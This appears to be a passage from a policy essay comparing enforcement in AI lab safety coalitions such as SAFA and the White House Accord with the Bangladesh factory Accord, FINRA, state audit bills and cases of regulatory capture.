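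In 2016 the unions used their right to arbitration to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time or helped to pay for the repairs. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million. No government regulator took part. The brands had signed a contract with unions that wanted it enforced, and courts in the brands' home countries could make them pay.

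The programmes nevertheless reported similar results. By the end of 2018, each said its factories had made about nine-tenths of the repairs its engineers had called for, and the Alliance reported that a larger share of its factories had finished every repair. On these figures, binding arbitration and union seats made little difference.

Several things limit the comparison. The Accord covered more than twice as many factories, some factories supplied brands in both programmes, and each programme counted its own repairs. The Alliance also operated alongside the Accord, so its members would have looked bad if their factories had fallen far behind the Accord's.

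More importantly for AI, the members of both programmes were the brands, not the factories. Both programmes could discipline a factory without an arbitrator, by threatening to stop its orders, but only the Accord gave an outsider a way to punish the brands. Labs in a safety coalition are in the brands' position, so the Alliance's success with factories is little evidence that labs would restrain themselves without outside enforcement.

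The Accord also lasted longer. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while most of the Accord's brands signed a new agreement and later extended the model to Pakistan. But a factory owner's legal case in Bangladesh threatened to close the Accord's local office, and in 2020 the Accord handed its work there to a new council in which factory owners hold a third of the seats. The unions' contract bound the brands abroad but gave the Accord little protection against opponents in Bangladesh, where its inspectors worked.

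### What is known about SAFA

Demis Hassabis made the proposal behind SAFA on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted the United States to lead an organisation modelled on FINRA instead of creating a new federal agency. The organisation would test the most powerful systems before their release.

The labs first tried to involve the government. Stan reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order failed to win enough support within the administration. Li Jia adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. If this is right, two companies with a great deal at stake helped to remove SAFA's backstop before there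 was a body to capture. They did so openly, but the effect on enforcement could be much the same as that of capture.

Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The labs' own statements, such as OpenAI's in The Straits Times, describe SAFA only as work in progress, though one news aggregator has since described it as launched. In late September the working group was still discussing who might run it.

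Li Jia describes four planned functions:

- SAFA would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- It would set qualifications for auditors of models and labs.

The last of these could matter most, because if customers or governments came to expect a SAFA-qualified auditor, the labs would collectively decide who may check them. If the qualifications excluded a critical evaluator, a lab that disliked the evaluator would not have to end its contract. But the same rules might equally keep out unqualified consultants, so to tell which was happening, an outsider would have to look at which auditors failed to qualify and why.

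Two of the people under discussion also have ties to organizations the body would affect. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to the Trump White House, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of these people had not been formally approached. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but Barnes would be advising a body that sets qualifications for METR and its competitors, and Christiano has a role at the foundation of a company the body would oversee.

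SAFA's scope is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments, though they could come under its standards if their models reached capability thresholds that SAFA itself would set. The working group had not decided how membership would work or whether SAFA should test models directly. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for all the tests they want.

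| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Registration with the SEC under federal law | Agreement among the labs |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, after public comment | Nobody outside SAFA |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the trade | Not set out |
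| Appeals | To the SEC and then the courts | Not set out |
| Board | More public than industry members | Undecided |
| Money | Mostly fees from thousands of firms | Probably mostly from a few large labs |

Without the law behind it, SAFA resembles FINRA mostly in subject and ambition. The number of members matters too. FINRA can expel one of about 3,000 firms with little effect on its budget, whereas expelling one member might lose SAFA a third of its founders and much of its budget.

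SAFA could still discipline its members if expulsion hurt them for some other reason. Lisa Bernstein's "Opting Out of the Legal System" (1992) describes how New York's diamond dealers settled disputes through their own club. Nobody would trade with a dealer who defied its rulings, so the club seldom needed the courts. The club is an exception to the claim that discipline needs an outside punisher. But labs don't depend on each other for business as the dealers did, because they sell to outsiders. A lab would fear expulsion from SAFA only if customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members, and the enforcement would then still come from outside.

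### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a government behind it but gives that government nothing to enforce. It is a single page, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

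1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent the model from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
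4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The companies also promise to meet so they can agree on standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The structure is sensible and resembles how a bank manages risk, but it has two large gaps. The White House announced no way to enforce the promises, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers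 requires anyone to publish the findings.

Ordinary consumer law gives the promises a little force. The FTC can take action against a company that deceives its customers, so a signatory would risk such action if it advertised an audit that never took place. But Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

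Hindustan Times also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, so neither company was excluded from the meeting.

On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set the first dates, which CNA lists from a White House statement:

| Step | Date | How firmly the White House put it |
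|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" to do so |

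Deadlines make a vague promise easier to check. In January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that refuses will stand out if the others answer. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a report by Semafor, calls the Accord "nonbinding", and nobody announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards that the auditors would check. An auditor could use that month to learn the company's systems, or even help improve the standards. But four weeks is very little time to hire someone for a new kind of work, which favours firms that already have a relationship with the lab. In November, OpenAI had already linked its narrow agreements with outside assessors to the Accord. If such agreements count as hiring an auditor,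 a company could meet the December date without giving anyone more access than before.

The wording also leaves the board committee the least certain of the four layers, although it is the only one with authority over the chief executive. Directors can dismiss a company's managers, at least in principle, whereas an auditor can only report its findings to the directors.

### What state laws can add

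American states can supply parts of the backstop that the federal government has declined to provide. Two California bills and one Illinois bill address different parts of the problem.

SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in California in 2025, would let private bodies certify AI developers. These bodies would apply to the state's attorney general, who would judge their plans for reducing risk and their independence from the industry, and could later withdraw recognition. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get some protection if sued over an injury or damaged property. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar arrangement. The penalty for failing is the loss of that protection, so the strength of the incentive depends on how much a developer fears lawsuits.

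In the same year, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, which covered the auditors themselves. From January 2027, anyone carrying out an AI audit required by state law would first have to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to that agency. Enrolment is much weaker than approval, because a register shows who the auditors are but not whether they are competent or independent of the companies they audit. The bill would also have little effect until another law required an audit.

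Illinois's SB 315 would supply that missing part by requiring large developers of frontier models to undergo outside audits. This would change a lab's position more than either Californian bill. A lab that skipped a required audit would break the law, whereas under the White House Accord it would only break a promise. The requirement would also help labs that behave well, because rivals could no longer save money or time by refusing to be audited.

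The size of the penalty would still matter. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a company that earns billions, that is far below the fine required in the calculation above, which was nearly half a period's earnings even if detection were certain. A legal violation has other consequences, such as bad publicity, worried investors and stronger claims for anyone who sues, and these may deter a lab more than the fine does.

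A state law also binds developers that do business in the state but haven't joined SAFA, the Accord or the Frontier Model Forum, which reduces the advantage they gain when members hold back. But differing state rules could require several overlapping audits of the same model, and few evaluators have staff to spare. A shared list of approved auditors would prevent some of this duplication.

### Whether legal power invites capture

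Giving an industry body a role in law makes it more valuable to whoever controls it. Large labs gain little by manipulating SAFA's rules if its approval is optional, but if every developer needs that approval to sell a model, they can gain a great deal by making the tests too expensive for their competitors. George Stigler's theory predicts that they would try, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC has made a similar point about antitrust exemptions.

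Credit ratings show another way a legal role can do harm. From 1975 American regulators increasingly wrote the ratings of recognised agencies into their rules, for example on how much capital a broker must hold. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were then selling "regulatory licences". Companies needed a rating to satisfy the rules, whether or not it was useful to investors. In the years before the financial crisis of 2008, the main agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. If a law required AI audits but set no standard for their quality, labs would have the same reason to buy whichever audit was easiest to pass.

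Legal power also gives companies a reason to cheat the inspectors. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced the accountants' system of peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose funding audit firms cannot withhold. KPMG obtained confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, partly through people it had hired from the board. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating on staff training exams.

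This case is also the best reply to the objection. Nobody needed to steal the old peer reviewers' plans, because the large firms passed their reviews anyway. KPMG cheated because the new inspections could hurt it, and the authorities had the power to investigate and punish the cheating. Similarly, dealers' capture of NASD was serious but ended in public findings, payments and a new structure. But when members of a private forum quietly remove a strong proposal, they break no law, and nobody has a duty to find out.

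The danger Stigler described is real, but keeping a body powerless is a bad way to avoid it. Lawmakers can guard against it better by requiring the body to publish draft rules and members' comments, give smaller developers a right of appeal, and exempt models that pose little danger. They can also let an attorney general withdraw the body's recognition, as SB 813 proposed.

Lawmakers would still have to choose between approving one body and approving several. If there is only one, the largest labs need to win over just that body, and it may be hard to replace. If there are several, labs can shop for the most lenient, much as polluting plants in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors. The state could prevent this by assigning each lab to a body, but the labs would then lose the choice that makes a private body attractive to them.
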